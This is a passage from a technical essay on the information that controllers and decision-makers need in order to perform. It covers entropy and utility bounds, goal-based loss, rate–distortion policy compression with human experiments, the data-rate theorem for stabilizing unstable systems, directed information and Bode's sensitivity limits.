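where E stands for the average and B_u is the largest improvement that any blind policy achieves from any starting distribution.

This bound is hard to interpret, because it adds bits to units of utility. It's also trivial, since it remains true without the information term. Each pair of starting state and action has its own average improvement. A policy's overall improvement is a weighted average of these values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. But a blind policy can reach the largest value if the environment always starts in the state from the best pair and the policy always takes the action from that pair. No sighted policy can achieve a larger improvement, however much information it uses.

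Suppose the switch is worth 1 when it shows 0 and nothing when it shows 1. The best pair is a switch that shows 1 and a regulator that flips it, which gives a baseline improvement of 1. If a fair coin sets the switch instead, a regulator with a perfect sensor raises the average value from 0.5 to 1. That improvement is only half the baseline, even though a blind regulator achieves nothing with the same coin.

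The utility bound has no information term because learning the action doesn't change the average utility of the starting state. If we sort the episodes by action and average the starting utility within each group, the average over the groups, weighted by size, equals the average over all the episodes. In the earlier proof, the information term appeared because learning the action lowers the average entropy of the starting state. That term comes entirely from the curvature of entropy as a function of the probabilities, whereas expected utility is linear in them.

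Information does of course help to raise expected utility. The bound has to hold the starting distribution fixed to show it. Take any sighted policy and compare it with a blind one that uses each action equally often but pays no attention to the state. The two policies differ only in the joint distribution of X and A, and the divergence between those distributions is I(X;A). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how far two distributions can differ in the probability of any event, given their divergence. If the utilities range from 0 to 1, it follows that the gain in expected utility over the best blind policy is at most

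√(½ ln 2 × I(X;A)), or about 0.59 × √I(X;A)

For the switch, this is close to the truth.

| Sensor is wrong | I(X;A) in bits | Gain over blind control | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.5 | 0.589 |
| 10 times in 100 | 0.531 | 0.4 | 0.429 |
| 49 times in 100 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The utility gained per bit of information varies widely, from about 35 units for the worst sensor in the table to half a unit for the best. Small amounts of information yield much more utility per bit than large ones because the gain can grow with the square root of the information. Still, a policy that gains a known amount over blind control must carry some minimum of information, so the answer to the open question is yes once the starting distribution is fixed.

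Majumdar and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Performance Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control and Policy Learning*, derived a more refined bound for robots. They defined a measure of how much information a robot's sensor provides about its task, and used a generalized form of Fano's inequality, which relates information to the chance of guessing correctly, to prove that this measure limits the highest expected reward the robot can achieve. Irrelevant detail from the sensor does not raise this limit, as it can in a bound that uses only I(X;A). Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, studied information about the environment's dynamics rather than its state. They proved that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward conveys exactly n log m bits about an environment with n states and m actions,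 if all possible dynamics are equally likely beforehand.

### Utility in bits

The difficulty may only be that utility isn't measured in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a way to convert a preference into bits, using a ranking of the outcomes and a probability distribution over what would happen without optimization. The optimization power of an outcome is −log₂ of the probability, under that distribution, of an outcome at least as good. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and the regulator achieves the second best, that probability is one quarter, so the outcome's optimization power is 2 bits.

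Optimization power has a clear meaning, but using it as the measure doesn't restore the bit-for-bit limit set by information. A regulator that knows the 50-bit password can deliver one particular million-bit message, which would happen by chance with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁵⁰. Its optimization power is therefore 1,000,050 bits, from 50 bits of information. The direct analogue of the theorem is trivial for this measure too, because average optimization power is just expected utility with a particular utility function.

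Wentworth proposed a different conversion, which treats maximizing expected utility as minimizing the average length of a description of the world. Every outcome gets a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility, and a code based on these probabilities gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. Each extra unit of expected utility then shortens the average description by one bit. But as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out, this makes the number of bits depend on the scale of the utility function. Doubling every utility doubles the bits without changing any of the regulator's choices. Whether one bit of information yields one bit of this kind therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

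### Closeness to a goal distribution

Success can also mean that the distribution of outcomes is close to a goal distribution, rather than that it has low entropy or a high average. The goal distribution may itself have high entropy. In poker, for example, opponents can exploit a player who always responds to the same situation in the same way, so the best strategy mixes raising, calling and folding in certain proportions.

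The Touchette–Lloyd theorem already concerns distance between distributions, but it is about moving away from a distribution rather than toward one. With n possible states, the entropy of X equals log₂ n minus the divergence of its distribution from the uniform one, so lowering the entropy means moving away from uniform. The same proof works for any other fixed distribution, and each bit of information still allows at most one extra bit of divergence over the baseline, provided that the baseline's success is also measured as divergence from that distribution.

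The proof fails when success means moving the outcomes towards a target distribution. Its fourth step relies on the fact that mixing episodes with different actions can't lower the entropy of the outcomes. But mixing can bring the outcomes closer to the target. Suppose a switch has one button that sets it to 0 and another that sets it to 1, and the target is for each position to be equally likely. Pressing only one of the buttons misses the target, but a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them reaches it exactly, without any information about the state.

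In August 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail Research, the group to which Harwood and Altair belong, derived a bound for this case. The fellow declared significant use of two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the proofs. The bound uses a loss, which measures how far a policy is from its goal. Let q(y|x) be the goal distribution, which may depend on the state, and p(y|x) the distribution that the policy produces. The loss is the average divergence between the two:

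L = Σ P(x) D_KL(q(·|x)‖p(·|x))

If the goal is a single outcome, the loss in each state is −log₂ of the probability of reaching it. The loss is 0 bits when success is certain, 1 bit when the chance is even, and infinite when success is impossible.

The theorem compares a policy with others that have only restricted information, Z. For someone who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, Z might be the season, while X also includes the day's weather. The bound applies to I(X;A|Z), the information that the actions carry about X beyond what Z supplies. If Z is empty, the baseline policies are blind. In either case, they face the same starting distribution as the policy being tested, so the baseline can't assume a known password.

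For a policy that reaches its goal exactly, the argument is short. Suppose Z is empty.

1. Replace the policy with a blurred version, which takes each action equally often overall but ignores the state.
2. In each state, the two policies have different distributions of actions. The divergence between them, averaged over the states, is I(X;A).
3. The environment applies the same dynamics to both. By another form of the data-processing inequality, this can't increase the divergence, so the outcomes of the two policies differ by at most I(X;A) bits on average.
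4. The original policy's outcomes match the goal, so this difference is the loss of the blurred policy. The best blind policy has no greater loss, which gives L_blind ≤ I(X;A).

For policies that succeed completely, one bit of information therefore removes at most one bit of loss. The password lock is no longer an exception under this measure. A blind regulator that has to deliver a fixed message succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so its loss is 50 bits, regardless of the message's length. A regulator that knows the password has no loss, and its actions must carry at least 50 bits of information. Clearing the register of a million random bits gives the same result.

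### Umbrellas and repairs

The fellow's first example shows how the entropy bound can fail in an everyday case. It rains on half of all days. Each day, a person goes out with an umbrella, goes out without one, or stays at home. The goal is to be outside and suitably equipped for the weather, and the outcome records only whether the person succeeds.

Someone who always makes the right choice about the umbrella turns one bit of uncertainty about the weather into a constant outcome, which reduces entropy by one bit. A person who stays at home every day achieves the same reduction without knowing the weather, because they always fail. The best blind policy therefore also reduces entropy by one bit, and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives a lower bound of zero. If success is instead measured by distance from the goal, staying at home has infinite loss. The best blind policy is then to go out every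 day and toss a coin for the umbrella, which succeeds half the time and has a loss of one bit. The new bound therefore shows that the successful person's choices carry at least one bit of information about the weather, which is exactly the amount they carry.

Another of the fellow's examples is a service that can break down in six ways, with five possible repairs. The calculation is easier if the six faults are equally likely and there are three repairs, each of which fixes two faults. An engineer who always picks the right repair then reduces the entropy from 2.58 bits to zero.

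For the entropy baseline, suppose that only the four faults that the first repair can't fix occur. A blind policy that always tries the first repair then leaves the service broken every time, which removes 2 bits of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem attributes only the remaining 0.58 bits to the engineer's information. The best blind policy for restoring the service picks a repair at random and succeeds one time in three, so its loss is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The engineer's choices carry exactly this much information, because she uses the three repairs equally often and the fault determines her choice. The new bound is also well above the old one in the original version with five repairs.

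In both examples, the entropy baseline is high because a blind policy can fail reliably. An observer who knows the regulator's goal can rule out such policies, and the new bound uses that knowledge. This makes it less suitable when the observer doesn't know the goal, in which case a bound that depends only on entropies may be the only option.

### The correction for imperfect policies

Most policies do not reach their goal exactly, and for these the theorem needs a correction term that allows the reduction in loss to exceed the information. A slightly careless version of the umbrella policy shows why. Suppose the person always goes out but makes the wrong choice on one day in a hundred, whatever the weather. The probability of success is 0.99, so the loss is 0.014 bits, compared with 1 bit for the best blind policy, a reduction of 0.986 bits. But the person's choices carry only 0.919 bits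 of information about the weather, so a bound without the correction would be violated by about 0.07 bits.

The discrepancy arises in the last step of the argument above. When the policy's outcomes no longer match the goal, the difference between the two losses no longer equals the divergence between the two policies' outcomes. The loss averages over the outcomes the person wants, while the divergence averages over the outcomes that occur, and these differ on the rare days with the wrong equipment.

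With the correction included, the theorem still gives a positive lower bound for a policy that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, while the entropy bound remains at zero. The proof of the general case is much longer than the one for perfect policies because it treats several kinds of outcome separately. Its author relied on language models, so it is worth waiting for an independent check of the correction's exact size, but anyone can verify the result for perfect policies from the four steps above.

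The new baseline is also easier to calculate. The Touchette–Lloyd baseline requires a search over all starting distributions, which can be difficult in a large environment. For the goal-based bound, an observer can start with a policy that chooses among all actions at random, then repeatedly shift probability towards the actions that bring the outcomes closer to the goal. The fellow proved that this procedure converges on the best policy with restricted information, provided at least one action has some chance of producing each outcome the goal requires. The method is older, as the fellow acknowledges, and other fields call it the Richardson–Lucy algorithm. Stopping early gives an approximate answer with a known margin of error, which still provides a lower bound on the information.

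A goal-based baseline can still be too generous. In another of the fellow's examples, a policy labels pictures of cats and dogs, which are equally common. It can choose a label itself or defer to an existing label that is almost always right. The best blind policy always defers, so its loss is close to zero. A policy that examines every picture and labels it correctly uses one bit of information per picture, but the bound can't show this because deferring works almost as well.

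## The least information a given level of performance requires

With the starting distribution fixed, Pinsker's inequality showed that a gain in expected utility requires some information, but it gave only an approximate minimum. Shannon's rate–distortion theory of data compression gives the exact minimum. Storing a photograph in fewer bits loses some quality, and the theory gives the fewest bits that keep the loss within a chosen limit. For a regulator, the state corresponds to the photograph and the action to the stored copy.

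Let U(x,a) be the expected utility of taking action a in state x, averaged over the possible outcomes. The rate–distortion function is

R(u) = the smallest I(X;A) of any policy P(a|x) with E[U(X,A)] ≥ u

The state distribution, the dynamics and the utilities are given, and only the policy varies. There is no separate blind baseline, unlike in the goal-distribution theorem, because the best blind policy is already on the curve, at the point where the information is zero.

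### The form of the best policy

Van Dijk's doctoral thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013), explains how to solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers. Information is in nats here because natural logarithms keep the formulas short. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

1. Combine the two aims into one quantity to minimize, I(X;A) − β E[U(X,A)], where β is a positive number that sets how much utility matters.
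2. Raise P(a|x) slightly. The information changes at the rate P(x) ln[P(a|x)/P(a)], and the expected utility at the rate P(x) U(x,a).
3. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy can change only by moving probability from one action to another. At the minimum no such move helps. In each state, ln[P(a|x)/P(a)] − βU(x,a) must therefore be the same for every action in use.
4. Call that common value −ln Z(x) and rearrange:

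P(a|x) = P(a) exp(βU(x,a)) / Z(x)

The best policy starts from the overall frequency of each action, P(a), and shifts probability towards the actions that are good in the present state. P(a) is the average of the policy over the states, so the policy and P(a) depend on each other. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts with a guess for P(a), computes the policy, averages it to get a new P(a), and repeats. For a single decision, this converges on the minimum information.

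A very large β gives the policy that reaches the highest possible utility with the least information needed to do so. As β approaches zero, the information falls to zero and the policy becomes the best blind policy. In Van Dijk's example, a channel has to reproduce a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the penalty is the size of the error. Always answering 0 gives an average error of 1, and answering at random gives 8/9. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches always answering 1, which lowers the average error to 2/3.

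Perfect performance can also need less information than the state contains. Suppose the answer doesn't matter when the number is 2. Always answering 0 in that case uses 0.92 bits, while tossing a coin between 0 and 1 uses 0.67, because the answer then depends less on the number. Randomness did not help reduce entropy, but it reduces the information needed whenever several actions are equally good.

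### Matching one of two states

In the simplest task, the state is a fair coin flip, and an action is worth 1 if it matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy takes both actions equally often, so the formula gives e^β/(1 + e^β) as its probability of being right. The least information needed for an accuracy of p is 1 − h(p) bits, where h is again the entropy of a biased coin.

| Accuracy | Least information, in bits | β | Price per bit at which this accuracy is best |
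|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no finite price |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 4.60 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 0 |

No policy can reach 90 per cent accuracy with less information. If you know the action, learning whether it was right tells you the state, so the uncertainty about the state given the action can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the action was right. At 90 per cent accuracy that second uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the action must remove at least 0.53 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty.

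Some policies use more information than the minimum their accuracy requires. A regulator that is always right about tails and right 80 per cent of the time about heads also has an accuracy of 90 per cent, but its actions carry 0.61 bits. An observer who knows only the accuracy can therefore calculate the minimum, but not how much information the regulator uses.

### Sequences of decisions

In most tasks the utility of an action depends on what the agent does next. Reinforcement learning, the study of how to collect reward over time, deals with this through the Bellman equation:

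Q(x,a) = Σ P(y|x,a) [r(x,a,y) + V(y)]

Here r is the reward for one step, and V(y) is the agent's expected total reward from state y onwards under its policy. Q(x,a) replaces U(x,a) in the formula for the best policy. Since Q and the policy depend on each other, the algorithm updates them in turn until both stop changing. Van Dijk reports that it converges well in practice, though nobody had proved that it must.

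*An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden* (Polani, 2011) uses this method to study how an agent's body and surroundings change the information it needs. The agent starts in a random cell of an 11 × 11 grid and moves north, east, south or west until it reaches a goal. Each step carries a penalty of one unit, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. The goal is in the north-east corner in one version and in the centre in another. A third version keeps the goal in the corner but shuffles the labels of the four moves separately in every cell, so "north" may mean west in one cell and south in the next. The shuffle happens once, before the agent works out its policy.

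| Goal | Average steps, best policy | Information per step, in bits | Average steps, blind policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 10.1 | 0.166 | 14.5 |
| Centre | 5.5 | 1.17 | about 205 |
| Corner, labels shuffled | 10.1 | over 1.1 | over 222 |

The first two information figures follow from counting cells. With the goal in the corner, both north and east shorten the route from 100 of the 120 other cells, so the agent can choose between them at random and needs no information. The remaining 20 cells are in the goal's row or column, where only one of the two moves shortens the route, and picking it takes one bit. The average is one sixth of a bit per step. With the goal in the centre, all four moves are equally common overall. In 100 cells the agent needs one bit to narrow the four moves down to two, and in the other 20 it needs two bits to narrow them down to one, an average of 1.17 bits per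 step.

The walls explain the difference between the blind policies. An agent that goes north or east at random slides along the wall into the corner. Nothing guides a blind agent to the centre, so it can do no better than a random walk to get there.

Shuffling the labels changes neither the map nor the shortest routes, and someone watching the agent move would notice no difference in strategy. But the information required per step rises almost sevenfold, because the agent now has to know which cell it is in to know what its actions do. A device could translate the labels back for the agent, but the device would then need the information about which cell the agent is in. Polani concludes that a body whose actions have consistent effects does part of the agent's cognitive work.

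An agent's surroundings can also include other agents. In *Information-theoretic Cost of Decision-making in Joint Action*, Trendafilov, Polani and Ferscha simulated two agents taking turns to move one object across a grid. The more one agent worked against the other, the more information the other needed. With a hostile partner, the best route followed the wall, which stopped the partner from pushing the object back in one direction.

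These per-step figures assume that every cell is equally likely, but an agent following its own policy would visit some cells more often than others. They also treat each decision separately. Tishby and Polani instead add up the information over the whole future of a task, which they call the information-to-go. Each step contributes two terms, averaged over what may happen:

log₂[P(y|x,a)/p̂(y)] + log₂[P(a′|y)/p̂(a′)]

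where a′ is the next action and p̂ stands for what an observer would expect without knowing the previous step. The second term is the information in the agent's choice. The first measures how far the environment's response narrows down the next state. The total obeys an equation of the same form as Bellman's, so one algorithm can balance future information against future reward. In statistical physics the balance corresponds to a free energy, with β as the inverse of temperature. Low values of β give nearly random walks through a maze, and higher values give more direct routes.

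The information-to-go therefore includes more than what the agent itself must know. In a grid of 121 cells where moves always succeed and p̂ treats all cells as equally likely, the environment's term is log₂ 121, or 6.9 bits per step. The agent's choice among four moves averages at most two bits if p̂(a′) matches how often the agent makes each move. Tishby and Polani state that they count both terms, and they leave the agent's share over a whole sequence to later work.

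### A floor or a price

On one reading, R(u) is simply a lower bound on the information a policy needs to achieve utility u. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a study of mice, uses the curve this way, treating rewards above it as unachievable and rewards below it as suboptimal. The bound follows from the state distribution and the utilities, so it holds for every policy, regardless of what carries it out or whether information is scarce.

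On the other reading, the agent gives up some reward to use less information. Dividing the quantity in step 1 by −β turns the problem into maximizing E[U] − I(X;A)/β, so 1/β is the penalty for each nat of information. The economist Christopher Sims built rational inattention on a related idea in 2003. He argued that people have a limited capacity for information, so they respond slowly and imprecisely to economic news even when it is freely available.

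Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's 2013 theory of information-theoretic bounded rationality penalizes an agent in proportion to the divergence of its policy from a default policy. Averaged over the states, this divergence equals the mutual information I(X;A) plus the divergence of the agent's overall action frequencies from the default, so it is at least I(X;A).

If using information reduces an agent's utility, we can make predictions that don't follow from the minimum information requirement alone. Suppose that each bit reduces utility by half a unit in the matching task. Perfect accuracy takes one bit, so its net utility is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as guessing. The best choice is to be right 80 per cent of the time, which takes 0.28 bits and gives a net utility of 0.66. If the reward for a match doubles, the best accuracy rises to 94 per cent. An agent with a fixed capacity of 0.28 bits would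 stay at 80 per cent however large the reward. Both agents are on the same curve, so a single measurement of reward and information can't distinguish them.

### People under time pressure

Psychologists call I(X;A) "policy complexity", and they call reducing it by giving up some reward "policy compression". Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested policy compression on 200 people online. In each block of trials, participants saw one of three images at a time and learned which of three keys earned a reward.

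In one task, two of the three images had the same best key and the third had a different one. Participants had two seconds to respond in one block and one second in another. With less time, both policy complexity and reward fell, by about half the standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also pressed the shared key more often for the third image, where it was wrong, but did not press the second-best key more often for the other two. The factor P(a) in the formula predicts this, since a policy with little information about the image defaults to the most frequent action. Standard reinforcement learning, which lacks that factor, does not predict this bias, and neither did the working-memory model that Lai and Gershman tested.

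Another task fit the theory less well. One key always earned the reward for all three images, and two of the images also had a second key that was just as good. Participants preferred the shared key, as predicted. Pressing only that key would have earned every reward with a policy complexity of zero bits, but participants' policy complexity was only slightly lower than in the control block, where each image had its own key. Participants had to discover the shared key first, which may partly explain why the reduction was so small. A habit of repeating frequent key presses could also produce the bias in both tasks, so the experiment doesn't establish that people minimize mutual information in particular.

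### Whether mutual information measures the cost

The main objection to treating mutual information as a measure of how much work a decision takes is that the two need not match. Suppose one person presses a key according to whether a large number is odd or even, and another according to whether it has an odd or even number of prime factors. If both answers are equally common and both people are always right, each uses one bit per decision, but the second task is far harder. Mutual information also doesn't account for how similar the options are. Telling 49 dots from 51 takes one bit if both are equally likely, and so does telling 10 from 90, which is much easier.

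Van Dijk discusses a related objection by Sinanović and Johnson. Mutual information depends on how often each state occurs, and an experimenter can't reproduce the frequencies that an animal meets in the wild, so the measured value may be a poor guide to the animal's normal processing. Van Dijk's reply, that the full distribution is known in a simulation, answers the objection for grid worlds but not for animals.

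Coding theory gives a more general reply. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* describes mutual information as the average number of bits needed to encode a policy with arbitrarily small error. The connection between seeing and acting must carry at least that much, whatever else the brain does. The corner-seeking agent shows a limit of this argument, since a single message cannot contain one sixth of a binary digit. Tishby and Polani note that such coding results hold for long runs or for many decisions that share a channel, and a single decision may need more.

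Response times give some support to the reply. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, gave participants six images, seven keys and deadlines of two seconds, one second and half a second. Responses took about 0.27 seconds longer for each extra bit of policy complexity. Using more of the keys seemed to add a little more time, but that effect was no longer statistically significant under another way of counting keys. But the deadlines limited response times and also lowered complexity, so part of the relation between the two comes from the design.

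Thirteen participants used six or seven keys but earned less than they would have by always pressing a safe key with a small guaranteed reward. Their choices depended little on the image, so a penalty on mutual information alone would be small even though their responses varied.

The coding argument supports only a minimum on the resources a brain needs to act. A brain could use far more resources to work out the right action than to transmit it, and the total could vary widely between tasks with the same I(X;A). Trendafilov and colleagues call the link between information and metabolic energy use a hypothesis, and they leave out what it takes to acquire the information. Polani likewise leaves out what it takes to learn the policy. These omissions don't weaken the floor, which limits how well any policy can perform with the information its actions carry, regardless of the resources that information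 requires.

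## Information per unit of time needed to keep a system stable

Most regulators act repeatedly, and each action changes the state they face next. Someone balancing a stick on a fingertip has to keep watching it, because any lean grows, and an error too small to see now will be large a second later. The person therefore needs a continuing supply of information, which we can measure in bits per step or per second.

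### The data-rate theorem

The simplest system of this kind has one variable:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

Here x is the distance from the target and u is the controller's action. If the controller does nothing, the distance doubles at every step. A sensor measures x exactly but can send the controller only a few bits per step.

Suppose the controller knows that x lies between −1 and 1.

1. The sensor sends one bit, the sign of x. If x is positive, it lies between 0 and 1, so the range of possible values is half as long as before.
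2. The system doubles x, which stretches the range to between 0 and 2.
3. The controller chooses u = −1, which moves the range back to between −1 and 1.

The range is now as long as it was at the start, so one bit per step only holds the uncertainty steady. With two bits, the sensor can report which quarter of the range x is in. The range then halves at every step, and x approaches the target.

If a controller responds to two starting positions with the same actions, the gap between the two positions grows 1,024-fold over ten steps. To bring every starting position back into the original range, the controller therefore needs at least 1,024 different sequences of actions, and it can choose among them only by using the sensor's messages. Those messages must carry at least ten bits over the ten steps, however well the controller is designed.

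A linear system with several variables has several modes, which are patterns of deviation that each grow or shrink by their own factor λ per step. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the general result, which they credit to Nair and Evans. Stabilization over a digital channel is possible if and only if the channel's rate R, in bits per step, satisfies

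R > Σ log₂|λ|

where the sum covers the modes that don't shrink by themselves. If one mode triples at each step, another doubles and a third halves, the channel must carry more than 1.58 + 1 = 2.58 bits per step. The third mode adds nothing, because its deviations die out without any control.

For a light stick with a weight at the top, the lean grows exponentially at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the stick's length. A one-metre stick therefore needs about 4.5 bits per second to stay balanced, and a ten-centimetre stick needs about 14.3. This fits the experience that a pencil is harder to balance than a broomstick, although reaction time matters too.

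The formula has no term for the controller, so a person, a computer and a mechanical linkage all need the same minimum rate to balance the same stick. But the minimum depends on which actions are available. In the example above, every action shifts x by a fixed amount, which can't shorten the range. If the controller could also clamp the stick upright, it could keep the stick balanced without observing it.

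### Disturbances and precision

One bit per step is no longer enough once there are disturbances. Suppose that at every step something pushes x by up to B in either direction. Let C be the largest distance from the target that x could have. With M different messages, the sensor can narrow the range to 1/M of its length. The system then doubles what remains and the disturbance adds to it, so the largest possible distance becomes

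C′ = (2/M) × C + B

With two messages, C grows by B at every step. With three or more, it settles at a fixed value.

| Messages | Bits per step | Largest distance in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no limit |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3B |
| 4 | 2 | 2B |
| 8 | 3 | 1.33B |
| 16 | 4 | 1.14B |
| unlimited | unlimited | B |

The controller needs the first bit because the system is unstable, and the rest to achieve the required precision. No amount of information can bring the distance below B, because the latest disturbance arrives after the controller has acted.

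Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the minimum number of distinct messages needed at each step to stabilize a system that grows by a factor of *a* per step is ⌊*a*⌋ + 1, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. If *a* is 1.2, for example, two messages are enough, which is one bit per step. The theoretical minimum is log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits per step, but reaching that average requires a channel whose number of messages can vary from step to step.

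Their result also covers disturbances with no maximum size, if very large ones are rare enough. A fixed division of the range fails here because a disturbance will eventually push x far outside the range. Kostina and colleagues therefore have the sensor use an occasional bit to report whether x is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting while the sensor tests larger and larger ranges, then resumes normal control once x is inside one.

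When a channel is unreliable, a high enough average rate does not guarantee stability, because the controller also needs its information on time. Suppose each message carries ten bits but has a 30% chance of being lost. The channel still delivers seven bits per step on average, far more than the one bit required. But the distance doubles with each loss, so k losses in a row, which have probability 0.3ᵏ, multiply its square by 4ᵏ. Since 0.3 × 4 is more than 1, the average squared distance grows without limit. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that for many noisy channels, the probability of a large deviation can at best fall as a power of its size, so extreme deviations are far more common than under a normal distribution.

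### Chaotic systems

In a nonlinear system, the growth factor can vary with the system's state. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that holding such a system at an equilibrium requires an information rate given by the same sum of logarithms, with the growth factors measured near that equilibrium. Keeping the system within a region, or stabilizing it from any starting state, is a different problem.

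Touchette and Lloyd worked out an example in their letter of 2000, using the logistic map:

x(t+1) = r × x(t) × [1 − x(t)]

where x lies between 0 and 1. With r = 4, a value of 0.75 stays at 0.75. But 0.76 becomes 0.730 and then 0.789, so the error roughly doubles at each step. A method devised by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke keeps the system near such a point by adjusting r slightly whenever x comes close.

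The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the factor by which a small gap grows per step, measured in bits if the logarithm has base two. For r = 4 it is 1 bit. If every available action stretches small gaps, a blind controller does best by choosing the action with the smallest exponent, λ_min. Its baseline is −λ_min, so by the one-step bound, a controller that prevents the entropy from growing needs at least λ_min bits per step. To keep x within an interval of length ε, it has to measure x to within ε × 2^(−λ_min). For example, if the exponent is 1 bit, the controller has to measure x to within 0.005 to keep it within an interval of length 0.01.

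These figures are minimums. In the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, r depends on x, so some parts of the interval stretch by more than the smallest factor. Touchette and Lloyd saw this in their simulations.

The result also depends on staying near the target. Around x = 0.5 the map compresses intervals instead of stretching them, so values between 0.49 and 0.51 map to values between 0.9996 and 1. If a blind controller started there, its uncertainty would fall fiftyfold. Touchette and Lloyd avoid this by restricting control to a region where every action stretches intervals.

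### Why mutual information misleads inside a loop

In a single step, the state comes before the action, so I(X;A) can only come from the action's dependence on the state. In a loop, actions also affect later states. Suppose a controller sets a switch to 0 or 1 at random at every step without observing it, and the switch stays there until the next action. Each state after the first is then a copy of the previous action. Over 100 steps, the records of states and actions have 99 bits of mutual information, even though no action depends on the state of the switch.

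Directed information separates the two directions. James Massey defined it in 1990, building on work by Hans Marko in the 1960s. From states to actions over n steps, it is

I(Xⁿ→Aⁿ) = Σ I(X₁,…,Xᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁,…,Aᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n. Each term is the information that the states so far provide about the present action, for someone who already knows all the earlier actions. For the blind controller every term is zero, because each action is a fresh coin toss.

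*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) describes Massey's conservation law, which accounts for the missing 99 bits. The mutual information between the two records equals the directed information from states to actions plus the directed information from past actions to states. For the blind controller, the directed information from states to actions is 0, and that from past actions to states is 99 bits. Transfer entropy, a related measure, includes only the influence of past states, often over a limited number of steps.

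The distinction between mutual and directed information matters for the data-rate theorem because mutual information can exceed a channel's capacity when the channel's output affects its later input. If a channel outputs random bits regardless of its input, and each output becomes the next input, the records of inputs and outputs share nearly one bit per step, though the capacity is zero. Directed information through the channel can't exceed its capacity. *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (Martins and Dahleh, 2005) therefore states the stability requirement in terms of directed information, which must flow through the channel at a rate of at least Σ log₂|λ|.

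Directed information is a statistical measure, so a positive value doesn't prove that one signal causes another. A flash of lightning helps predict thunder, so the directed information from the light to the sound is positive. But blocking the light would not stop the thunder, because the electrical discharge causes both. This is less of a problem in an engineered loop, where the designer knows what else could affect the signals.

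### Limits on suppressing disturbances

Stability only means that deviations don't grow without limit. Engineers usually also want to reduce the effect of disturbances, and in 1945 Hendrik Bode published a formula that limits how far feedback can do this. A disturbance, such as the wind that buffets an aircraft, is a mixture of slow and fast fluctuations. Let S(ω) be the factor by which the control loop multiplies the size of fluctuations at frequency ω. If S is one half, the loop halves them, and if S is 2, it doubles them. For linear control with at least one step of delay and a controller that is itself stable, Bode's formula is

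average of log₂ S(ω) over all frequencies = Σ log₂|λ|

If the system is stable without control, the right-hand side is zero, so halving the fluctuations over half of the frequencies doubles them, on average, over the other half. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface elsewhere. If the system is unstable, with one mode that doubles at every step, the loop has to amplify fluctuations by a factor of 2 on average.

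The information-theoretic explanation also covers nonlinear controllers. A controller chooses each action before the next piece of the disturbance arrives, so the action can cancel only the part that is predictable from the past. It shifts the distribution of the unpredictable remainder without changing its entropy. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, used this reasoning to show that no causal controller of a linear system can bring the average below Bode's value if the disturbance is Gaussian and the signals settle into a steady statistical pattern.

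They then gave the controller a preview, as when a driver sees a pothole before the wheels reach it. If the preview comes through a channel with a capacity of C bits per step, the limit becomes

average of log₂ S(ω) ≥ Σ log₂|λ| − C

so each bit of preview per step lowers the limit by one. For a system that is stable by itself, one bit allows the controller to halve the disturbance at every frequency at once. Martins and colleagues also constructed a case with Gaussian noise in the channel in which the controller reaches the limit exactly.

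The 2005 paper by Martins and Dahleh considered a controller that has no preview and receives all its measurements through a channel of capacity C. Take the average of log₂ S again, but count only the frequencies at which the loop reduces fluctuations and enter zero for the others. The total reduction, measured this way, is at most

C − Σ log₂|λ|

The channel must first carry the information needed for stability, and only the remaining capacity can help suppress disturbances. If one mode doubles at each step, stability uses 1 bit per step, so a channel that carries 3 bits per step has 2 left. The controller could use these to reduce fluctuations by a factor of 16 over half of the frequencies, since half of log₂ 16 is 2. Bode's limit still applies to the average over all frequencies, so the loop would have to amplify fluctuations 64-fold, on average, over the other half. A larger channel allows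 deeper reductions, but these increase the amplification at other frequencies.

The disturbance itself also sets a limit. Fang, Chen and Ishii (2018), in *Fundamental Limitations of Feedback and Networked Feedback Systems*, proved a lower bound on the variance that remains under any causal controller. The bound depends on how close the disturbance is to Gaussian noise with no pattern over time. For such noise, feedback can't reduce the variance at all. If each value of a Gaussian disturbance is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, at least 19 per cent of the variance remains. Both limits hold even if the channel has unlimited capacity.

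### Molecular noise and swimming bacteria

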